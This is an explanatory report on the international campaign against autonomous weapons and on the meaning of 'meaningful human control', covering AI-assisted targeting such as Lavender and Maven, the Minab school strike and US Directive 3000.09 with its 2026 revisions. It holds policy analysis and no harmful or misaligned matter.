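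### How AI researchers changed the argument

In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on dangers from powerful technologies, released an open letter on autonomous weapons at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. Its opening, reprinted in Portside's *Autonomous Weapons*, gives the example of armed quadcopters that search for and kill people who meet certain criteria, and expressly excludes remotely piloted drones from the category. The letter says autonomous weapons could be feasible within years.

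The letter's main concern was an arms race. Unlike nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons would need no rare materials, so the signatories expected them to become the "Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", cheap enough to reach terrorists and dictators. Buyers could use them for assassinations or to kill members of one ethnic group. Better software would increase this danger by helping machines tell people apart, whereas Human Rights Watch had worried mainly that machines would be unable to do so.

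The signatories also wanted to protect their own field. They compared themselves to chemists and biologists who had supported bans on chemical and biological weapons, and feared that military uses would turn the public against AI. They asked for a narrower ban than the campaign did, on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", which would still allow ships' defences against missiles. The Future of Life Institute (2015) counted 20,171 signatures, 2,981 of them from AI and robotics researchers. Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk were among the other signatories.

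The journalist Evan Ackerman replied in IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, that the technology was too easy to obtain for any ban to work, and that engineers should try to make armed robots behave ethically. Ronald Arkin repeated there that such robots might save civilians. Three of the letter's supporters, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Toby Walsh, answered Ackerman that a treaty could prevent an arms race even if it didn't stop every individual who wanted to build a weapon. Their answer is reasonable for weapons made in factories, but a treaty would do much less to stop small groups from adapting commercial drones.

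In August 2017 more than 100 founders and directors of AI and robotics companies wrote to the CCW that they felt "especially responsible" because others might turn their technology into weapons. Human Rights Watch (2017), speaking for the campaign, drew diplomats' attention to this statement.

### "Slaughterbots" and its critics

The Future of Life Institute and Russell released the short film *Slaughterbots* in November 2017 and showed it to diplomats at the CCW in Geneva. In the film, a company's chief executive presents a palm-sized drone that recognises faces and carries a few grams of explosive, enough to kill someone by striking the head. He boasts that a $25 million order could kill half a city. Unknown attackers then use the drones to murder politicians from one party and thousands of politically active students. Russell appears at the end to say that the drones only combine and miniaturise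 existing technologies.

Paul Scharre, writing in IEEE Spectrum, accepted that most of the components existed but found the film's scenario unconvincing. He rejected its assumptions that governments would mass-produce tiny drones for killing civilians, that nobody would develop effective defences, and that terrorists could obtain the drones in large numbers and use them well. He also worried that the film would frighten people without informing them.

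Russell, Tegmark and two colleagues replied in the same magazine that the danger would arise even if no government intended a massacre. If armies bought the weapons in large numbers for ordinary military use, some would reach other hands, as assault rifles had. They also doubted that defences designed for soldiers would protect a city's population.

Evidence from the war in Ukraine partly supports both arguments. Small armed drones have spread widely, and civilians have had little protection from them. But nearly all of these drones have pilots, most are much larger than the ones in the film, and nets over roads stop some of them. The film's central prediction, that people who could never have recruited enough pilots would carry out mass killings, remains untested. The film also made the weapons look futuristic, which did not help campaigners persuade diplomats that the subject was urgent.

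### Research on the campaign's strategy

Carpenter's 2014 book *"Lost" Causes* explains why some issues attract international campaigns and others do not. She argues that a few prominent organisations act as gatekeepers. For weapons, these are Human Rights Watch and the ICRC, and smaller groups tend to wait until one of them takes up an issue. This campaign fits her account well. Researchers had called for a ban for years with little effect, but the subject reached the CCW's agenda just twelve months after Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*.

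Other causes may have contributed. Drone strikes were in the news, the Pentagon had just published its directive, and several campaigners were looking for a new project after the treaty on cluster munitions. We cannot tell from one case how much each mattered. The second gatekeeper, the ICRC, joined in May 2021, when it recommended banning some autonomous weapons and restricting the rest. Human Rights Watch's *International Committee of the Red Cross Backs Killer Robot Ban* (2021) called this a possible turning point, because no recent arms treaty had succeeded without the ICRC. More than five years later there is still no treaty, so the support of both gatekeepers has not been enough.

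Rosert and Sauer, who advised campaigners to put dignity first, also compared the campaign with those against blinding lasers and landmines, and concluded that it was copying methods that did not suit autonomous weapons. Photographs of people who had lost a leg or their sight made the earlier cases easy to understand. Autonomous weapons cause no distinctive injury and can look exactly like remotely piloted ones. Engineers can also add autonomy to almost any weapon, which makes it hard to define what a ban would cover. The name "killer robots" attracted journalists but had the drawback of reminding people of science fiction.

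The campaign had no leading government either. Canada had led the negotiations on landmines and Norway had led them on cluster munitions, but by early 2020 only 30 states supported a ban on autonomous weapons, and few were influential military powers. Rosert and Sauer therefore advised campaigners to stay in the CCW and press it to decide by majority vote instead of consensus. They also recommended asking for a positive duty to keep weapons under human control, which would not require defining a category of banned weapons.

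Others thought the campaign had waited too long to leave the CCW. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning 'Killer Robots'* notes that opponents of landmines and cluster munitions each left after one failed conference, whereas this campaign stayed through two five-year cycles, partly because of the pandemic. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) urged states to negotiate elsewhere. Leaving would have avoided the veto that consensus gives each member, but the military powers would probably have stayed away, as they did from the landmine treaty.

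### The campaign in 2026

The coalition, now called Stop Killer Robots, grew from 54 member organisations in 25 countries in its early years to 160 in 66 countries by May 2020, and more than 270 by 2025.

The campaign's demands have changed in the direction that Rosert and Sauer recommended. *Crunch Time on Killer Robots* (2021), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, proposes a treaty covering every weapon that selects and engages targets based on sensor data. States would have a general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. They would ban all autonomous weapons that target people, as well as weapons that by their nature operate without meaningful human control, and would regulate the rest. This would leave some autonomous weapons legal, whereas the 2013 statement had called for a comprehensive ban.

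Stop Killer Robots once presented autonomous weapons as a future danger, but its August 2026 briefing, *Taking the next step, protecting humanity*, says that armies are deploying them, for example in Ukraine. Their deployment makes the subject more urgent, but it weakens the comparison with blinding lasers, which states banned before anyone relied on them.

According to the briefing, 130 countries support a legally binding instrument. This is a much broader position than support for a ban, which 30 countries had backed in 2020, because a binding instrument could consist mostly of restrictions. More than 70 states, 66 of them CCW members, had said they were ready to negotiate from the expert group's draft text.

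The coalition wanted the CCW's review conference in November to order a year of negotiations. If a few states blocked this, it suggested using Article 8 of the convention, which lets a majority of members, at least 65, call a negotiating conference. The 66 members would have been just enough, but a government ready to negotiate by consensus may not want to force a conference on objecting states. The question did not arise, because the conference agreed to spend two years drafting an instrument, without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

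## What human control requires

The treaty that Stop Killer Robots now proposes depends on the phrase "meaningful human control". The phrase brings together several earlier worries about autonomous weapons, because someone who really controls an attack can notice that the enemy is surrendering, answer for the result and decide to spare a life. But people who favour human control can disagree about what the human must do, and soldiers have approved attacks over which they had little control.

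### Where the phrase came from

In March 2013 a British defence minister told parliament that the operation of weapons would always be under human control. Article 36, the British group that had called for a ban a year earlier, responded in April with a paper proposing a duty in international law to keep individual attacks under *meaningful* human control. Its director, Thomas Nash, called the government's promise important but warned, as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Rage Against The Machines*, that Britain risked "sleepwalking into an acceptance of fully autonomous weapons" unless ministers explained what they meant.

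In a debate that June, a minister repeated the promise and added that a person has always helped to set the parameters when defensive weapons operate automatically (Parallel Parliament, *Lethal Autonomous Robotics*, 2013). On that view, setting limits beforehand can count as control. Article 36 (2015) later told members of parliament that control had to mean more than pressing a button when a computer prompts it.

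Diplomats quickly took up the phrase "meaningful human control", which Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in a report for ICRAC, attribute to its "constructive ambiguity". Governments could use it to support a ban, by saying that autonomous weapons lacked such control, or to oppose one, by saying that their own weapons had it. Delegates could also start talking without first settling where automation ends and autonomy begins.

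It was unclear even what the human should control. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, observes that many people dropped Article 36's reference to individual attacks. They could then mean control over a weapon system, over its selection and attack of targets, or over each attack. An army that decides when to launch a Harpy has some control over the weapon, but nobody in it chooses which radar the weapon hits. Britain later accepted that defining "human control" was an essential first step for the formal talks due in 2017, a position Article 36 welcomed in *UK government*.

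### The parts of control

Article 36 (2016) proposed four elements of meaningful control. First, the technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. Second, users should have accurate information about the weapon, the result they want and the place where they will use it. Third, they should be able to make a judgement and intervene in time. Fourth, someone should be accountable.

Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, turned such principles into practical measures in a joint study by SIPRI and the ICRC. They describe three types of control:

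- **Limits on the weapon:** which types of target it may attack, how far and how long it may search, and when it must switch itself off.
- **Limits on the environment:** for example, using it only where there are no civilians, or keeping civilians out with barriers and warnings.
- **Human supervision:** people who watch the weapon and can intervene.

A calculation shows how the first two types work. Suppose a drone looking for military trucks flies at 100 kilometres an hour and scans a strip one kilometre wide. In half an hour it searches 50 square kilometres. If each square kilometre contains 20 civilian vehicles, the drone examines 1,000 of them. If its software mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a military truck, it will make, on average, one mistake in half an hour and six in three hours. If the commander instead sends the drone to an area with only one civilian vehicle per square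 kilometre, it will make a mistake on about one half-hour mission in 20.

Limiting the number of attacks also helps. A drone that may attack only once can act on at most one of the six mistakes, although the limit doesn't make that attack more accurate. An inspector can check limits like these in a weapon's settings or in the mission orders, which is much easier than checking whether control was "meaningful".

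Users also have to understand what triggers the weapon to attack. An officer who knows only that a drone "finds trucks" cannot judge whether it is safe to let it search a street. She needs to know how it reacts to buses, ambulances and burnt-out vehicles, and time to think about who is in the street that day. RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that as machines get faster, the central question for commanders is when human judgement takes place. Judging early allows more time to think, but the facts may change before the attack.

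Being able to stop the weapon helps with such changes if someone notices them and a signal can reach the weapon. Where the enemy jams radio links, a drone that automatically aborts its mission when it loses contact may be safer than one with a stop button. For weapons that act too fast for anyone to intervene, *Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes "advance control directives", in which commanders set out before deployment what the system may do.

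### Tracking and tracing

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven published the most influential theory of meaningful human control. They built on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of moral responsibility, which held that people control an act if it comes from a process that is their own and responds to reasons. A sleepwalker lacks this control because he would not stop even if he had a good reason to.

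Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions for human control. The first, tracking, requires the people and machines together to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances (*Meaningful human control*, 2021). If there is a good reason not to attack, the system should not attack. The second, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand what it can do and be in a position to take moral responsibility for it (*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, 2026). *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) adds that the theory is meant for systems involving many people, only some of whom must meet the conditions.

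The Phalanx gun does fairly well on both. The main reason to fire is that a missile is about to hit the ship, and the software checks for exactly that. At sea, few civilian objects behave like an incoming missile. Trained officers know what the gun reacts to and decide when to switch it to automatic.

It can still fail, as it did during an exercise in the Pacific in June 1996, when the Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down an American plane towing a practice target. Both crew members ejected and survived. The gun could not respond to the fact that the plane was friendly, so tracking depended on a person waiting until the plane was out of range. Investigators found that the gunnery officer had given the order to fire too early. Although tracking had failed, the mistake was easy to trace to someone who should have known better.

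If an officer instead sent a drone to search a city district for two hours and attack military trucks, the drone would have to respond to many more reasons. One truck may carry ammunition while another of the same model carries bread, and the soldiers in a third may be climbing out with their hands up. Software that recognises only the shape of the truck would miss these differences. Tracing is also difficult, because the engineers who understand the software don't know the district, and the officer who does may not know how the software will behave there. The army would have to train her until she could predict its behaviour reasonably well, or keep the drone out of the city.

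Neither condition requires a person to approve each attack. A weapon in an empty stretch of sea might meet both without anyone watching it, and having a person approve every target on a screen may not be enough to meet either. Asaro, who wants a considered human decision before each life is taken, would find these conditions too permissive.

The theory also leaves open whose reasons count. A drone can follow its operator's immediate order and still frustrate the commander's larger aim, for instance by blocking a street he wanted to keep open for an evacuation. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* also discusses the view that a system must respond to the reasons people ought to have, not just the reasons they act on. On this view, the Russian pilots who hunted civilians around Kherson did not have meaningful control over their drones. That is an odd use of "control", since the pilots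 steered the drones exactly where they wanted. It seems clearer to say that they had control and used it to commit crimes.

### When people trust the machine too much

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the radar of an American Patriot battery detected a British Tornado returning to Kuwait. The software classified it as an anti-radiation missile heading for the battery. The crew sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but received no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. They fired, killing both airmen. A British inquiry found that the software's criteria for identifying such missiles were too broad and that the crew's training had not prepared them to recognise false alarms. A person approved the attack, but almost all of that person's information came from the system that had misclassified the aircraft.

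Ten days later, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. In his 2018 book *Army of None*, Paul Scharre recounts that the system had reported a ballistic missile, and that an officer ordered the launchers made ready while she waited to see what it was. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, although nobody had decided to shoot. John Hawley, an army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot for years, blamed shallow training and uncritical trust in automation. He thought it unrealistic to expect people to watch a machine that is nearly always right and step in the few times it is wrong.

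Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's answer too readily. In a study published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for it in 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. After giving a first answer, some received a recommendation from a human analyst or an AI system. They could then change their answers.

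People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew a lot. This suggests that a short introductory course could make operators worse at supervising AI. The participants were members of the public and nobody's life depended on their answers, so the experiment cannot show how often trained soldiers would rely on AI too much.

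The best-known allegation about soldiers concerns Lavender, the Israeli software that scored people in Gaza as suspected militants. In April 2024, +972 Magazine cited six anonymous intelligence officers in a report that early in the war, officers often spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. One officer said he had added nothing as a human apart from a stamp of approval.

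One person spending 20 seconds on each check could get through all 37,000 people whom Lavender had reportedly marked in about 26 eight-hour days. At 20 minutes each, the work would take more than 1,500 such days. Checking that the target was a man might catch a case in which a militant's wife was using his phone, but it would not help a male civilian whom the software had mistaken for a fighter.

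The Israeli military denies using AI to identify militants and said that analysts had to verify independently that each target was lawful. That would mean the analysts judged the targets themselves and used the software only to organise their sources, whereas the officers' accounts imply that human approval was a formality for many of the strikes. No outsider has been able to compare those accounts with military records.

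### AI-assisted targeting in the Iran war

The American campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026 used AI on a much larger scale. The main system was Palantir's Maven Smart System. Klare (2026) explains in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that it combines satellite images, drone video, radar signals and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It can list and rank targets and suggest a unit and weapon to attack each one, letting a commander go from target to planned strike on one screen. It can then use damage reports to draw up a new list.

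People approve the strikes that Maven supports, so it is not an autonomous weapon. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign against Iran, said that humans would always make the final decisions and that AI cut some work from hours or days to seconds (DefenseScoop, *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*, 2026). The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, about 340 a day. Hudson (2026) writes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that Maven supported almost all of the strikes.

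These totals cannot be used to calculate how long anyone spent on each target, because many teams worked at once and had prepared many of the targets before the war. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former American official, said that reviewers had very little time and that mistakes would follow.

On the first day, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor gives the death toll as 156 civilians, 120 of them children, and Iranian sources give higher figures. Many people blamed AI at once. The evidence so far points mainly to people and old data:

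- The building had once belonged to a neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites a report that officers had set the target's coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.
- An analyst had noted changes at the site in 2019, but the note never reached the people choosing targets because the military's systems were not connected, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.
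- Commanders bypassed warnings that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date, as three sources told Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a CNN report from July 2026. The targeting platform itself displayed the warnings, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

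Former military officials told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that the base was probably on a target list that people had compiled over decades. They thought AI might even have prevented the attack by comparing old and new satellite images, which showed that someone had added walls and a separate entrance. But it is unclear whether Maven selected or ranked the site, and how carefully anyone reviewed it that day.

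A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that the school building was the intended point of impact. It also found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) notes that the American government had not directly accepted responsibility. By late November, the Pentagon had not released the findings of its own investigation.

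The missiles at Minab went where people had aimed them, so humans probably had not lost control of a machine. But those people lacked accurate information, one of Article 36's four elements. Someone who overrides a warning to save time has probably not done everything feasible to verify the target, as the laws of war require. A faster system increases the temptation to override warnings, because it produces more targets for the same number of reviewers.

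Larry Lewis, the analyst who had compared drones with crewed aircraft in Afghanistan, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. As of early July, the military had not ordered the full intelligence review that normally follows such a strike. An American official told CNN that the separate investigation was meant to replace it. There is little evidence yet that AI makes targeting safer for civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early uses of Maven in Somalia and found no such evidence.

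### Three phrases for the human role

Governments and campaigners use three main phrases for the human involvement they want.

| Phrase | Main users | Emphasis | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | Campaigners and many states | What people know about an attack and can do to direct or stop it | How much control is enough |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force | United States | The decisions of commanders and operators | Which level suits which weapon |
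| Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Draft texts of the UN expert group | Both judgement and control | Which contexts justify less of them |

These wordings can lead to different results for a weapon like the Harpy. A commander who knows an area well and sends a Harpy to destroy air defence radars there has used judgement about force, so the launch could satisfy the American phrase even if nobody can call the weapon back. Article 36's original version is harder to satisfy, because it requires control over the individual attack and nobody has chosen the particular radar. Under the Geneva wording, the launch's compliance could depend on whether the radars are in a desert or on city rooftops.

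In their 2016 memorandum *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*, Human Rights Watch and Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic prefer "control" to "judgement" because it covers both making a judgement and being able to act on it. American diplomats replied in a 2018 working paper that control does not guarantee judgement. An operator might control every part of a weapon and still press the button by reflex whenever it recommends a strike. The campaign group Article 36 had made almost the same point about pressing buttons, so the two sides are closer on this than their slogans suggest. They disagree more about who should decide how much human involvement is enough. The American phrase leaves that largely to the armed forces, which have their own approval process, while campaigners want a treaty to set a minimum.

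Britain uses its own term, "context-appropriate human involvement", and said in 2022 that weapons which identify, select and attack targets without it would be unacceptable. UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons* reports that British campaigners were pleased that the government recognised a limit but complained that it gave little detail about where the limit was.

### Whether the phrase hides disagreement

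Critics say that "meaningful human control" lets governments appear to agree when they do not. In 2018 the UN expert group acknowledged that such concepts needed to be "further elaborated and clarified" (quoted in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, 2021). In a 2015 primer, Horowitz and Scharre warned against a definition so strict that soldiers had rarely met it in any war. Bomber crews in the Second World War, for example, often could not tell what their bombs would hit. Campaigners can answer that wartime bombing was a terrible standard and that the law has become stricter since, but states are unlikely to accept a definition that also outlaws many of the missiles they use now.

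Armies still disagree about whether human control requires a person to control each attack or only to set the limits for a series of attacks. Vague words are common in the laws of war, and armies manage to apply "excessive" in the rule on proportionality, but that rule at least states what attackers have to compare.

In ESIL's *Filling the Empty Box*, an essay for the European Society of International Law, Amoroso and Tamburrini try to give the phrase firmer content. They use five levels of control that Noel Sharkey had proposed:

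1. A person considers the target before starting any attack.
2. Software lists possible targets and a person chooses among them.
3. Software selects a target and a person must approve it.
4. Software selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. Software selects the target and attacks without human involvement.

They would make the first two levels the normal rule and let states agree on exceptions, such as defences against incoming missiles. This gives diplomats something definite to negotiate over. But the levels describe only the form of a person's involvement. Approving a target after 20 seconds falls on the same level as approving it after a day of study, so a treaty would also need rules on the information and time a person has to decide.

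Even a strict treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover software that recommends targets, such as Lavender and Maven, because a person formally approves each strike. Governments could close that gap by setting similar standards for this software, such as a maximum age for the intelligence it uses or a second reviewer for any site near civilians.

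## National directives and company limits

The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The department first issued it in November 2012 and replaced it in January 2023. The directive sets up an approval process for autonomous weapons. It doesn't ban them or require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does. In June 2026, the president ordered the Pentagon to update that process. Some companies that sell AI to the military have tried to set stricter limits, and one of them, Anthropic, ended up in court against the government.

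### How Directive 3000.09 works

The Department of Defense's current directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), uses the common definition of an autonomous weapon system and includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Such a group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. Most of the Ukrainian drones that stay on target after losing their radio link would therefore count as semi-autonomous, and the Harpy as autonomous.

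Suppose the US Army wants a drone that searches a stretch of desert for tanks and attacks those it finds. It would go through these steps:

1. The army checks whether the directive applies. Mines, cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers by hand are all exempt. An armed drone that finds its own targets is not.
2. The army classifies the drone. It is autonomous, because the operator chooses only a type of target and an area. If it could attack only a column of tanks that the operator had picked out, it would be semi-autonomous and would not need senior review.
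3. The army looks for other exceptions. Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks do not need senior review if they target only equipment, such as incoming missiles. The Phalanx gun fits this exception, but a drone that hunts tanks does not.
4. Before formal development, three officials must approve the drone: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that commanders will be able to exercise appropriate judgement and that the drone will keep to the time and area they intend. They also need a testing plan and a preliminary legal review.
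5. Testers try the drone in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt to it, and look for behaviour that nobody anticipated.
6. Before the army can field the drone, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. They need the test results, a completed legal review, adequate training for operators, and evidence that engineers can quickly reprogram the drone if it misbehaves.
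7. If the army later makes substantial changes to the drone's algorithms, targets or operating environment, the new version needs both approvals again.

Weapons that do not need senior review must still pass tests and a legal review. The legal review partly addresses the worry that software updates could make a weapons review out of date, although someone has to decide which updates are substantial. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need".

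The directive calls for developers to reduce unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not to the lowest possible level. This standard is close to Simpson and Müller's tolerance level, but the directive sets no maximum error rate and does not require a weapon to be safer for civilians than human soldiers are.

### What the directive leaves open

When the Pentagon released the 2023 version of its directive, Horowitz told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Weapons that target people need senior review but are not banned. According to Lawfare, an American site on national security law, many people believe the directive is a ban, even inside the Pentagon.

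The directive does not require a human in the loop, though the belief that it does is just as common. In 2026 a Pentagon official told the news site NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities" (NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). If the directive required this, senior officials would have no autonomous weapons to review. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that the directive requires human judgement about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. Once a person has assessed the situation and decided to launch, the weapon can operate autonomously.

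Nobody outside the government knows how strict the senior review is in practice. FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* reports that, before the 2023 rewrite, Horowitz confirmed that no part of the department had yet triggered the full process. The military may have had no weapon that needed it. Or the prospect of a demanding review may have led developers to keep a human choosing the targets, in which case the directive restrained the military even though no weapon was rejected.

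The Pentagon has since declined to say which weapons it has reviewed (DefenseScoop, *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) argues that the public cannot monitor the policy or hold anyone accountable for it without this information.

Congress has gradually required more disclosure, at least to its own committees. The Pentagon must tell the committees about any change to the directive within 30 days and report every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. A law for fiscal 2026 also requires written notice within 30 days of each waiver, with the reasons and expected duration. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, point out that nothing requires a second notice if a waiver lasts longer than expected.

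The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, so it probably does not cover software that recommends targets, such as Maven. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain from finding a target to attacking it as a weapon system. That would bring such software under the directive, but it could also require senior officials to review much ordinary military software.

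### What changed in 2023

The Pentagon's own announcement, Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, called the core of the policy unchanged. The differences from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) are mostly in the details:

| | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves weapons | Two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Two under secretaries at each stage and the vice chairman |
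| Supervised defences exempt from senior review | Those protecting crewed bases and vehicles, if they do not select humans as targets | Also those protecting uncrewed vehicles; equipment must be the target |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other conditions |
| Rules specific to AI | None | Must follow the department's ethical principles for AI |
| Urgent waivers | Could not cover the legal review | No such exception, though another paragraph still requires legal reviews |

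The 2012 version also explicitly barred an uncrewed vehicle with semi-autonomous weapons from choosing its own targets if it lost contact with its operator. The 2023 version omits that rule, but it exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review only if they have no autonomous mode. A drone designed to choose its own targets when the enemy jams its link would therefore still need senior approval.

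A new working group advises officials on which weapons need review, and a flow chart sets out the questions to consider. Breaking Defense reported that experts welcomed these additions because the old text had been hard to follow. Clearer instructions can make it easier to get an autonomous weapon approved because developers know what evidence to provide. Human Rights Watch considered the new version an inadequate response to the legal and ethical problems because it regulated the weapons without ruling any out.

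### The 2026 order to rewrite it

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in national security. It gave the defense secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. It gives few details about what should change. The new version should allow for rapidly improving AI, respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's general policy. That policy includes removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also calls for rigorous testing and for AI that people can monitor and correct.

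The deadline passed on 3 September. No new version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to American policy. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued an update without publishing it, although it would then have had to notify Congress.

Democratic senator Ruben Gallego warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter that a hurried rewrite could weaken testing and lead to attacks on civilians or American troops. Gallego (2026) also suggested that an enemy might trick a poorly tested weapon into such an attack so that allies would close their bases to American forces. Horowitz told NOTUS he was less worried because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. He thought Congress should set out in law the human role in decisions to use force.

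Commanders have good reason to avoid weapons that might attack their own side, but friendly troops are easier to protect than foreign civilians, who carry no equipment to identify themselves. The Patriot incidents of 2003 show that even an army's own aircraft are not safe. The Pentagon's testing office lost about half of its staff in 2025 and faced a proposed budget cut of two thirds in 2026.

### Human judgement in the 2027 defence bill

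The Senate Armed Services Committee added rules on autonomous weapons to its draft of the annual defence bill in June 2026. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a text that would make "appropriate levels of human judgment" a legal requirement and explain more fully what it involves. Weapons would have to:

- allow human operators to supervise them;
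- include a way to intervene or end an attack, and to return to manual control;
- give operators enough information to monitor them;
- keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target.

The draft would also require the Pentagon to record failures and near misses. It forbids using AI for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but would allow AI to help choose nuclear targets. But it also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous systems.

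If Congress passed this text, the effect would depend on what counts as supervision. A Harpy-type weapon that flies without a radio link might not meet the requirement, because nobody could monitor it or call it off. But if a timer that ends the search counted as a way to end an attack, and a check before launch counted as supervision, little would change. The records could help narrow the responsibility gap, since investigators could see why a weapon attacked. The draft does not mention the directive's waivers, so it is unclear whether the deputy secretary could still waive the review process.

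The House draft is less specific. It would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy, which would have to include procedures for identifying the people who authorise, supervise and end each use of force. Basumallik and colleagues warn that detailed rules could soon become outdated and suggest letting them expire after a year or two unless Congress renews them. Congress was still working on the bill in early December 2026, and the final text may differ from both drafts.

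### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous warfare, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Combatant commands normally direct operations, while the army, navy and other services buy the equipment and train the troops. Hegseth wants this one to have some of the services' powers too, so that it can get cheap drones into use faster.

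Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that an internal memo of 30 November set a deadline of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. Officials planned to discuss the command's buying powers with Congress by the end of December, and the Pentagon planned to name its choice of commander by 7 January. According to the memo, Hegseth could delegate the powers he already had if Congress did not pass the necessary legislation.

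The command could make oversight easier, because one headquarters would know about drones now scattered across the services and could collect error reports and set common training standards. But it would also have a strong interest in approving weapons quickly, since its stated mission includes rapid production and "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying enemy weapons that cost more than one's own. Vincent lists deadlines for careers in robotics, buying powers and the choice of commander, but none for weapons reviews.

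Directive 3000.09 already applies to every combatant command, so the new command could not lawfully skip the senior review on its own authority. Special Operations Command has long had authority to buy its own equipment, and the directive lists it among the bodies that must test their weapons and submit them for review. An updated directive could add the new command to that list. The new command's reviews will be of little use, though, if the outside testing office lacks the staff to check its results.

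### British, Chinese and Russian policies

According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, the British defence ministry's 2024 rules on AI require "appropriate human oversight", and its wider doctrine promises meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". Britain has adopted the campaigners' phrase "meaningful human control" but not their demand for a ban on weapons that target people. Its rules also make named senior officers responsible for the ethical use of AI in each part of the ministry.

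In a 2022 paper, China classed autonomous weapons as unacceptable only if they meet all of five criteria: they are lethal, work without any human intervention, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately and learn to go beyond what people expected of them. This test is very narrow, since hardly any army would want such a weapon and adding an off switch would exempt it. Russia accepts that humans should keep control of weapons but thinks each state should decide how. Neither country has published a procedure as detailed as the Pentagon's, so outsiders know even less about how they approve their weapons.

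### The Political Declaration and the summits

In February 2023 the United States proposed a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which largely extends the US approach to other countries. States that endorse it promise to carry out legal reviews, test their systems, train the people who use them and have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses. They should also be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. An early version included a call for states to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the final text of November 2023 did not.

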